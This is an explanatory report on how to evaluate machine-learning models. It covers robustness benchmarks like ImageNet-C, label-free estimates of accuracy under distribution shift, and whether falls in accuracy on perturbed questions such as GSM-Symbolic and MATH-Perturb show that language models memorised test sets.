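Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) compared network designs on medical images in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*. Three networks sorted photographs of skin lesions into ten classes, and three others outlined structures in brain scans. The score for the brain scans is the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The adversarial images came from attacks on separately trained networks.

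| Task and network | Original images | Random noise | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, InceptionV3 | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.641 |
| Skin lesions, InceptionV4 | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.633 |
| Skin lesions, MobileNet | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.564 |
| Brain scans, SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| Brain scans, UNet | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| Brain scans, DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

UNet and DenseNet perform almost equally on the original scans, but noise lowers UNet's overlap by ten points and DenseNet's by only one. A hospital with a noisy scanner therefore has good reason to prefer DenseNet. But the size of the drop alone is a bad basis for choosing a model. On skin lesions, InceptionV3 has the smallest drop under attack, but InceptionV4 is ten points better on the original images and about equal under attack.

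Paschali and colleagues present adversarial tests as a cheaper alternative to collecting and labelling a diverse test set. They didn't check whether the more robust networks were also more accurate on images from another clinic, so their results can't show that adversarial tests can replace such a test set. Researchers have made that comparison for photographs, with many more models.

### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

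The best-known collection of artificially altered photographs is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. They altered the ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. This produced 75 test sets with the original labels.

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error. For each of the 15 kinds of corruption, the tester adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. If AlexNet averages 80% errors on blurred images and a newer network averages 60%, the newer network's corruption error for blur is 75%. The score is the average of these ratios, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

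A network can improve this score by being better at classifying images in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, to separate robustness from accuracy. They plotted ordinary models' accuracy on a shifted test set against their accuracy on the standard one, and fitted a line after rescaling both axes. A network's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy that the line predicts. If networks with 80% standard accuracy typically get 68% on the shifted set, one that gets 70% has an effective robustness of two points.

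"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included artificially altered images and unmodified images from new sources. Of these models, 86 had been trained or designed specifically to be robust. Many of the 86 had high effective robustness on the artificial alterations, meaning they were more accurate than their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set predicts. Most had little or none on ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

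Across the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between accuracy on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in the other. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. No single artificial alteration consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts, although some, such as changes in brightness, did better than others.

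Taori and colleagues tested models on sets of neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, and scored each model on the frame in each set that it handled worst. On one of the two video datasets, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicted from their standard accuracy. But their standard accuracy was so much lower that, among ResNet-50 networks, they still averaged 8.5 points below the ordinary model on the same frames.

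Training on much more data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. The best such model lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another model, trained on 300 million images, showed no benefit.

### A reply with new photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed with the conclusion that artificial corruptions reveal little about real ones. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. They also assembled ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet's objects, including paintings, toys and embroideries.

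Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images distorted by two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix combines simple changes at random, and DeepAugment passes each image through a second network with deliberately damaged weights. The error rate fell from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R but barely changed on ordinary photographs of the same classes (7.9% and 8.0%). Training on these distortions also lowered errors on ImageNet-C, which uses different ones. The researchers called their findings a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks.

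The results on their other two datasets support Taori and colleagues more than this phrase suggests. One dataset contains pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View, which a network sorts by type of business. A ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures from 2019 had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures of the same kind. The error rate was 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 27.7% on pictures from 2017, but 56.7% on pictures from France. None of the four kinds of distorted training images brought the French error rate below 55%. The other dataset contains photographs of clothes that vary in size, visibility and viewpoint, and the same methods helped little there either.

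The two groups mostly agree on the numbers. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also tested the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The groups draw different conclusions because they started from different natural shifts. Training on images with distorted textures prepares a model well for paintings and embroideries, and artificial blur approximates real blur well. But no pixel filter turns an American shopfront into a French one, and ImageNetV2's photographs differ from ImageNet's in ways nobody has fully described.

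A perturbation test can therefore predict accuracy on a new source when the perturbation resembles the difference between the sources. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), networks trained against small pixel changes stayed accurate on tissue images from a hospital they had not seen. The paper suggests that such changes resemble the differences between hospitals' images.

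### When ordinary accuracy is the better predictor

Held-out accuracy often predicts very well how models will rank on data from a new source. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared each model's held-out accuracy with its accuracy under various shifts in the data. For most shifts, the relationship between the two accuracies was close to linear after rescaling.

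The rescaling is the probit transform, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the line accounted for between 94% and 99.7% of the variation in nine of the ten listed pairs of datasets. These pairs included several replications of CIFAR-10 and satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, its training time or the number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely off it.

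They offer a simple mathematical case in which such a line has to appear. Each input is a point in a space of d dimensions, and the two classes form round clouds with standard deviation σ and centres at μ and −μ. On the new source, the centres shrink towards each other by a factor α, the clouds widen by a factor γ, and the centres also move by β in a random direction. Any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

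$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. When d is large, the right-hand side is close to zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that was right on 95% of old examples has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to 87.5% on the new source. A classifier with 90% falls to 81.5%. The better classifier stays better, but both lose accuracy, and the held-out data alone don't reveal the slope.

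The direction must be random. This condition fails for a shortcut, because the cue that changes at the new source is one the model has learned to use. It also fails when an adversary picks the direction after seeing the model.

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions too. In a task that detects tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on held-out data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at an unseen hospital. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as real images, so two kinds of random noise can lead to different conclusions about the same models.

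*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make accuracy on the old source and the new one negatively correlated. The five pneumonia networks had a similar pattern, in which the network with the highest held-out AUC had the lowest AUC at Indiana, although the cause there was a shortcut.

The line makes most corruption tests less useful than they look for choosing between models. Accuracy on corrupted images correlates with accuracy on a new source because both rise with ordinary accuracy, which a validation set already measures. The 0.24 correlation shows that the corruptions add little to ordinary accuracy on ImageNetV2. Corruption tests are more useful where the line doesn't hold, as with tissue slides, but a developer usually can't tell whether it holds without labels from the new source.

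### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

A developer often has plenty of images from the new source but no labels for them. Several methods estimate accuracy from these images, but none can work for every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that determining an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from labelled old data and unlabelled new data requires assumptions about the shift that, combined with the data, also determine how labels depend on inputs at the new source.

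Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it sees a shadow on the X-ray. At the old hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 90% of them and in 30% of the others, so the model is right on 80% of patients. At the new hospital, only 36% of X-rays show a shadow. There are two common explanations:

- The disease is rarer, but it looks the same in the patients who have it. Shadows in 36% of X-rays then imply a pneumonia rate of 10%, and the model's accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.
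- Shadows are rarer, but a patient with a given X-ray is as likely to be ill as before. At the old hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. The accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases. Someone has to know which explanation is right, or label some X-rays.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, a method that estimates accuracy on new images from a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The developer chooses a threshold so that the share of validation images with confidence above it equals the validation accuracy. If validation accuracy is 90% and 90% of validation images have a confidence above 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 75% of the images from a new source exceed 0.6, the estimated accuracy on them is 75%. The method assumes that the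 same threshold works for the new source.

They compared it with four other methods, and the table includes two of these, the network's average confidence and the rate at which two networks trained with different seeds agree (the approach of Jiang and colleagues). It gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after the networks' confidence was adjusted on validation data. The version of their method shown uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The last two rows test networks on subtypes missing from their training data, as if a network trained to recognise dogs were tested only on new breeds.

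| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement between seeds | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new sources | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The method is very accurate on the first four rows, but on new subtypes it is off by 11 to 18 points, enough to make a poor model look acceptable. Measuring these errors requires labels, so a user without labels would have no warning of them. Garg and colleagues also show that their estimate can be too high in a simple artificial problem when the reliable feature has a narrower range at the new source.

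Estimates can also come from invariance, which is measured with an actual perturbation. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) rotate each unlabelled image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or remove its colour, and compare the network's answers before and after. An image scores 0 if the answer changes; otherwise, its score is the square root of the product of the network's confidences before and after, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. The network's effective invariance is the average score over all images.

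Across 150 ImageNet models and eight test sets, the correlation between this score and accuracy was usually above 0.8. For a single network across the altered test sets of ImageNet-C, it was above 0.9. A developer could therefore corrupt the old validation images in many ways, fit a line relating accuracy to invariance, and use it to estimate accuracy on new images without labelling them.

The evidence is weaker for predicting failure on data from a new source than for ranking models. The 150 models range from old networks to some of the best of 2022, and the results of Miller and colleagues suggest that held-out accuracy would rank such a collection well too. The fitted line also has to apply to the new source. Garg and colleagues fitted one of the earlier confidence-based methods to labelled shifts with familiar subtypes and then used it on unfamiliar ones. The fit reduced its average error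 from 24 points to 13, which was still worse than their own method without any fitting. Deng and colleagues say they did not test shifts in geography and that networks built to ignore rotation may not follow the pattern. A classifier that gives every image the same label with full confidence also scores a perfect 1 on their measure, whatever its accuracy.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement less directly than Jiang and colleagues. The developer trains several networks and measures how often each pair agrees on held-out images and on new, unlabelled ones. On the probit scale, these agreement rates also tend to fall on a line, and where accuracy does too, the two lines have nearly the same slope. If the agreement line passes through zero and has a slope of 0.7, a network with 95% held-out accuracy gets an estimate of 87.5% on the new source. The developer no longer has to assume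 that the networks are calibrated, but must assume that the two lines match, which can't be checked without labels from the new source.

All these methods fail in the case of the portable scanner from the beginning of this section. Suppose another hospital uses that scanner for routine screening, so that the mark appears mostly on images of healthy patients. Networks that learned to rely on the mark would be wrong about most patients, yet they would be as confident as before, would agree with one another, and might well give the same answers when a tester rotates the image.

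Recent work still relies on assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied label-free estimates under strong assumptions about where the change originates, and it tries to handle simultaneous changes in the population and the data quality. *Suitability Filter* (2025) aims only to detect that performance has dropped. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes sharper guarantees for learning from unlabelled data, but notes that the usual guarantees depend on a quantity that developers generally can't estimate without labels from the new source.

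### What a failed or passed test establishes

A failed perturbation test reveals a weakness, but how much it matters depends on how often the change occurs in use. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, the ResNet-50 models correctly classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary images and 19.7% of heavily pixelated ones. If 5% of the images in use are that pixelated and the rest are like ImageNet's, average accuracy falls by 0.05 × 56.2, or 2.8 percentage points. If none are, this weakness doesn't lower accuracy. A developer can estimate the share by looking through unlabelled images from the new source, which takes much less work than labelling them. Adversarial changes are different because they occur only if somebody makes them.

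Passing a perturbation test shows robustness only to the changes tested, at the strengths tested. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem. Blurring or brightening an X-ray from Mount Sinai changes the hospital's marks along with the lungs, but it doesn't turn the image into one from another hospital. A pneumonia detector that recognises the hospital could pass such a test on every image and still do worse on X-rays from Indiana.

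## Does a fall in accuracy on altered questions show that a model memorised the test?

Every check so far requires the tester to know which examples the model trained on. Developers of language models often don't know this, because they train on text collected from the web, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, point out that searching the training text for every test item is prohibitively expensive. Some developers delete passages that share runs of words with a benchmark, but this misses paraphrases, and the developers of many recent models don't report whether they did any such filtering. People outside the company usually can't see the training text at all. A benchmark score may therefore partly measure accuracy on training data without anyone knowing.

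Altering the test questions is one way to detect memorisation. A model that worked out the answer to a question should also solve an equally hard variant, whereas a model that remembered the answer should fail if the answer has changed. Suppose a model has stored every test question and answers a new question by giving the answer to the most similar stored one. One stored question is about 12 loaves at 3 euros each, with the answer 36. If a tester changes 12 loaves to 15, the model still answers 36, but the correct answer is now 45. On a whole test altered like this, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. But if the tester only renames the baker, 36 is still right, so an alteration that keeps the answer can't expose this kind of memorisation.

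The size of the fall also depends on the model's ability. As with duplicates across an ordinary split, memorising a random share s of the test raises a model's accuracy by s(1 − c), where c is the share of such questions it can solve without having seen them. If the altered questions are equally hard and the memorised answers don't mislead the model, its accuracy falls by the same amount. With c = 60% and s = 25%, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. With c = 95% and s = 50%, it falls only from 97.5% to 95%, even though the model has memorised twice as much of the test, because it can solve most of the questions without memorising them.

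### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) picked 100 of its 1,319 test questions at random and turned each into a template in which a program can change the names and numbers. Each template has conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 variants from each template, giving 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Every prompt began with eight worked examples.

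Of the 25 models tested, 22 were less accurate on the variants than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and the older phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. Two of OpenAI's models changed little. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The paper's text reports a fall for every model, but its full results show three rises. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers.

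Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions harder. Adding one clause to each question lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 82.1% to 64.8%, and adding two lowered it to 44.8%. In another set, each question includes an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted those five kiwis. Accuracy on these questions fell by more than 65 points for the worst-affected model, and the most accurate model, o1-preview, scored 77.4%.

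Mirzadeh and colleagues offered two explanations. Some test questions may have been in the training data, which would have raised scores on the original questions. More broadly, they hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

Lower accuracy on the questions with extra clauses isn't evidence of memorisation, because those questions are harder than the originals. A model that had never seen GSM8K would also do worse on them. Only the basic variants, with new names and numbers, are about as hard as the originals, and most models' accuracy fell much less on those.

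### How much of the fall is noise

The score on the originals comes from only 100 questions. At 80% accuracy, its standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Most of the falls in accuracy are smaller than that. The 5,000 variants come from the same 100 problems, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 independent questions would.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance by comparing the 50 scores on the variants with the single score on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the 50 versions, so the average score has a standard error of about 0.5. The original score of 88.0% is 5.9 points above that average, or 12 standard errors, but this calculation treats the 88.0% as exact. If the original test is just one more version from the same templates, its score is only 1.7 standard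 deviations above the average, and chance alone would put a version at least that far from the average about 8% of the time.

Desi Ivanova and co-workers criticised the test in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, arguing that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. The critics treat each answer as a draw with some probability of being right. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a true reasoner would either always solve a given question or always fail it, whatever names it used. On that view any variation counts against the model, and they show that Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, does vary.

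This reply may be relevant to reasoning, but it doesn't support the case for memorisation. A model that has never seen a question and gets it wrong one time in ten also fails the standard. The variation between versions is also no larger than such mistakes would produce. If Phi-3.5-mini had an 82.1% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its 50 scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with the 3.4 observed.

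Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open-weight models again and analysed the results with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. For each model they fitted

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original) + u

where u is a separate offset for each of the 100 templates. A negative b means that variants are harder than their own originals. To see how far b could vary by chance, they fitted the formula to 2,000 bootstrap samples of the 100 templates.

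Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average over all 20. The change was statistically significant for only eight. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. Only phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant after a correction for this.

A fall that is not statistically significant may still be real, because 100 questions are too few to detect a change of a few points. The fall across 19 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all took the same 100 questions. If the originals were slightly easier than their variants, all the models would tend to score lower on the variants, whether or not they had seen the test.

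The re-run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. For five pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version, the 2024 results list the same accuracy on the variants for both models. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.4% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 74.6% in the 2024 results, and 47.7% for the base version of Gemma 7B, compared with 25.6%. They suspect that the model files have changed since, but a copying error would explain the identical figures more simply.

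### Larger numbers and other explanations

The original questions were slightly easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from all the questions and found that the variants contain larger ones. With the size cutoff that separates the two sets most, the share of numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For 12 loaves at 3 euros this is 1.08 + 0.48 = 1.56, and for 120 loaves at 3 euros it is 2.56, so each extra digit adds one. When they added this measure to the formula, larger numbers went with lower accuracy for four of the eight models, and the difference between variants and originals remained significant for only four. Number size doesn't fully explain the difference for the others, though. For Gemma 2B, being a variant multiplied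 the odds of a right answer by 0.42 before the adjustment and by 0.49 after it. The estimate changed little, but it became uncertain enough that it was no longer significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this possibility and dismissed it, because Gemma 2 9B does arithmetic of this size almost perfectly. In its written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences add up over several steps. If a question takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates give 95.7% accuracy on GSM8K questions and 93.4% on the variants, a fall of 2.3 points from arithmetic alone.

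Even a large fall in accuracy can be hard to explain, as with Phi-2. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked examples in several formats. In two of these formats, the model writes a short Python program and the computer does the arithmetic.

| Format of the worked examples | phi-2 on originals | phi-2 on variants |
|---|---|---|
| As in GSM-Symbolic | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Reworded | 45.0% | 37.0% |
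| Reworded, with headings | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Python program | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Python program, with headings | 66.0% | 63.8% |

When a computer does the arithmetic, phi-2 solves about as many variants as originals, so it can work out how to solve these problems, but its own arithmetic on the new numbers is unreliable. It may have memorised some of the sums in the originals, which would explain why it does better on those when it does the sums itself. For five of the other seven models, the fall in accuracy was no longer statistically significant in any of the four new formats. That could mean that the models relied on familiar wording, or only that they are very sensitive to prompt format.

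All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier. Długosz and colleagues did not re-test OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1-mini had shown no real fall in accuracy, but o1-preview had fallen from 96.0% to 92.7% and GPT-4o mini from 95.0% to 91.7%.

### Models contaminated on purpose

Nobody knows whether any of these models had seen GSM8K, so their results can't show whether altered questions detect memorisation. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately contaminating copies of two open models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained the copies for one to three passes on the test items of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA.

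One perturbation test changes the images and keeps the questions the same. For a photograph of a road sign with a speed limit of 35, another answer option, say 45, becomes the new right answer. A language model then describes a version of the scene in which 45 is correct, and an image generator draws it, keeping the outlines of the original. A model that has memorised the old answer will get the new item wrong.

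Image generators often failed to draw what the new answer required, so Park and colleagues checked the results by hand and kept only the items with an unambiguous answer. This left 495 of MMStar's 1,500 items and 440 of RealWorldQA's 765. (The text gives 478 for MMStar, but the percentages fit 495.) The check removed two-thirds of MMStar, and the items that remained were somewhat easier than average. The clean LLaVA got 37.8% of their original versions right, compared with 32.9% of the whole benchmark.

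The table compares the clean models with copies trained for three passes on MMStar. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model and updates only those.

| Model | Original items | Altered items | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, contaminated | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, contaminated | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |

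On the same altered items, accuracy fell for the contaminated copies but rose for the clean models. But a clean model should score about the same on two equally hard sets, so LLaVA's rise of 31.5 points means the altered items were much easier. Park and colleagues noticed that the new images often make the relevant detail more prominent, for example by enlarging a traffic sign that was barely legible in the original.

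When the altered items are easier than the originals, a fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of memorisation, because difficulty can't explain it. But easier items also make mild contamination harder to detect. Suppose LLaVA had memorised a share s of the original answers and always gave those answers to the altered versions, where they are wrong. It would score s + (1 − s) × 37.8% on the originals and (1 − s) × 69.3% on the altered items. The altered score is higher until s reaches about 24%, so a model that had memorised a fifth of the benchmark would still appear to improve.

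Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated whenever its accuracy falls, and they count it as an advantage that this needs no clean model for comparison. But the comparison is unnecessary only once somebody has shown, with clean models, that the altered items are no harder. The rule fails under CircularEval, a stricter way of scoring the same benchmark that counts an item as correct only if the model finds the right option in every rotation of the answer list. Under this scoring, the clean LLaVA's accuracy fell by 11.7 points and that of the contaminated copy in the table rose by 1.2, so the rule would have flagged the clean model and missed the contaminated one.

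They came closest to matched difficulty with NaturalBench, which pairs real photographs of similar scenes under different conditions. They trained copies of LLaVA on one photograph from each pair, the first half of the set, and tested them on both halves. LLaVA without this training scored 65.6% on the first half and 65.9% on the second. Copies trained for one pass scored about 80% and about 60%, and one copy trained for three passes scored 98.6% and 53.1%.

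Those copies were trained on little besides the test items. In real contamination, a few benchmark questions sit among a huge amount of other text. Park and colleagues imitated this by mixing RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 instruction-training examples and training for one pass. That model got 51.8% of the original items right and 50.0% of the altered ones, which they count as a detection. But the difference is only eight items out of 440. Even if just 100 of the pairs had one right answer and one wrong, chance alone would give the difference a standard deviation of ten items. The leak also didn't raise the score on the originals, since the clean model got 52.1% of them right.

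### Small changes and fundamental ones

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each, making as few edits as possible. Both variants have a new answer, but only the simple one can be solved by the original method.

MATH has separate training and test problems, and developers are free to train on the training problems. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from the training set and 115 from the test set, so comparing the two groups shows how legitimate exposure affects a model's scores. The table gives results for some of the 18 models.

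| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple variant | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple variant | All problems, hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 39.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 78.5% |

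MetaMath-13B, a model trained specifically for maths, is the clearest case of memorisation in this literature outside deliberate contamination. It solves almost a third of the training problems but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it does no worse on the variants than on the originals. The variants of the training and test problems are about equally hard for it, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. The same comparison gives no evidence of memorisation in o1-mini.

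Every model lost accuracy on the hard variants, typically between 10 and 25 percentage points. Those falls alone don't show memorisation, because the annotators deliberately made the problems harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of each model's mistakes by hand, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. The 40% is only eight mistakes, so the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere between about 20% and 60%.

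One of the paper's examples asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person chosen must therefore sit in the middle, so the probability is 1/36. Claude sometimes answered 1/12. It may have remembered the original question, but a model that had never seen it could also give that answer by overlooking the condition about order.

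In a more telling example, the original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the variant asks only for the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the variant, o1-mini still listed them all.

To test how knowing the original problem affects performance, Huang and colleagues also put that problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models on the simple variants. On the hard ones, it corrected many of the larger models' mistakes but caused almost as many new ones, so accuracy improved by less than five points for most models. Knowing the original problem can therefore make a model fail a variant it is capable of solving.

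### Graded profiles

A single fall in accuracy doesn't show how much alteration a model can handle, or which kinds. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested this on the 100 original questions from GSM-Symbolic, using seven kinds of alteration at five levels. Six kinds keep the numbers and the answer. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline or point out the problem. A language model wrote 5,673 altered questions, and 4,473 passed automatic checks, including one that the meaning had not changed.

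Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which got 98.0% of those right, the threshold is 78.4%. A dash means the model never fell below its threshold.

| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or changed layout | – | – | – | – |
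| Typing errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding with unneeded detail | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two strongest models handled everything except conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions. Irrelevant sentences, which sharply reduced accuracy in Mirzadeh and colleagues' 2024 tests, reduced it only for GPT-4o mini here, although Golsefid used different sentences and prompts. The five levels in the last row are different kinds of unanswerable question rather than increasing strengths. The three larger models usually noticed when a question lacked essential information, but they flagged only 7% to 8% of questions that rested on an impossible premise, while the much weaker Phi-4 mini flagged 47%.

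A good profile in Golsefid's design doesn't rule out memorisation. In six of the seven rows (paraphrase and layout share one in the table) the old answer is still correct, so a model that had memorised the 100 answers and recognised the questions would pass. A bad profile doesn't prove memorisation either, since a conflicting instruction can mislead a model on a question it has never seen. The profile shows which changes a model can't handle, and a developer who expects untidy input can learn more from the row for typing errors than from any overall fall in accuracy.

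### When a fall does show memorisation

A fall in accuracy shows memorisation only if the altered questions are as hard as the originals for a model that has seen neither. Surface similarity doesn't establish equal difficulty. The hard variants of MATH problems differ from the originals by only a few words, and LLaVA's altered images keep the outlines of the old ones. The numbers in GSM8K and its variants differed so little that the designers dismissed the difference. The most direct check is to test both sets on a model known to have seen neither.

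The tester also has to compare each variant with its own original. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 originals right and 72 of their variants. If these were separate sets of questions, the difference of 8 points would have a standard deviation of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. With pairs, only those in which the model gets one question right and the other wrong matter. If the model solved just the original in 10 pairs and just the variant in 2, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 12, the difference would still be 8 points, but the chance of such a split would be about 22%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two accuracies.

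With a clean reference model, the tester can subtract the effect of difficulty:

excess fall = (original − variant) for the suspect − (original − variant) for the reference

For the contaminated LLaVA in the table, the excess is 16.2 − (−31.5), or 47.7 points. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it overstates how much the benchmark score was inflated. Contamination raised that score by about 16.5 points, from 37.8% to 54.3%. The rest of the excess comes from altered items that the clean model solves and the contaminated copy gets wrong.

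Few clean reference models exist for a public benchmark. A model whose training text predates the benchmark can serve as one, but it is likely to be weaker, and weaker models may lose more accuracy on larger numbers, as phi-2 did. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same model's fall in accuracy on training problems and test problems. MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell 25.0 points on altered training problems and rose 2.6 points on altered test problems, an excess fall of 27.6 points. If the test problems also leaked into the training data, this method underestimates the excess fall.

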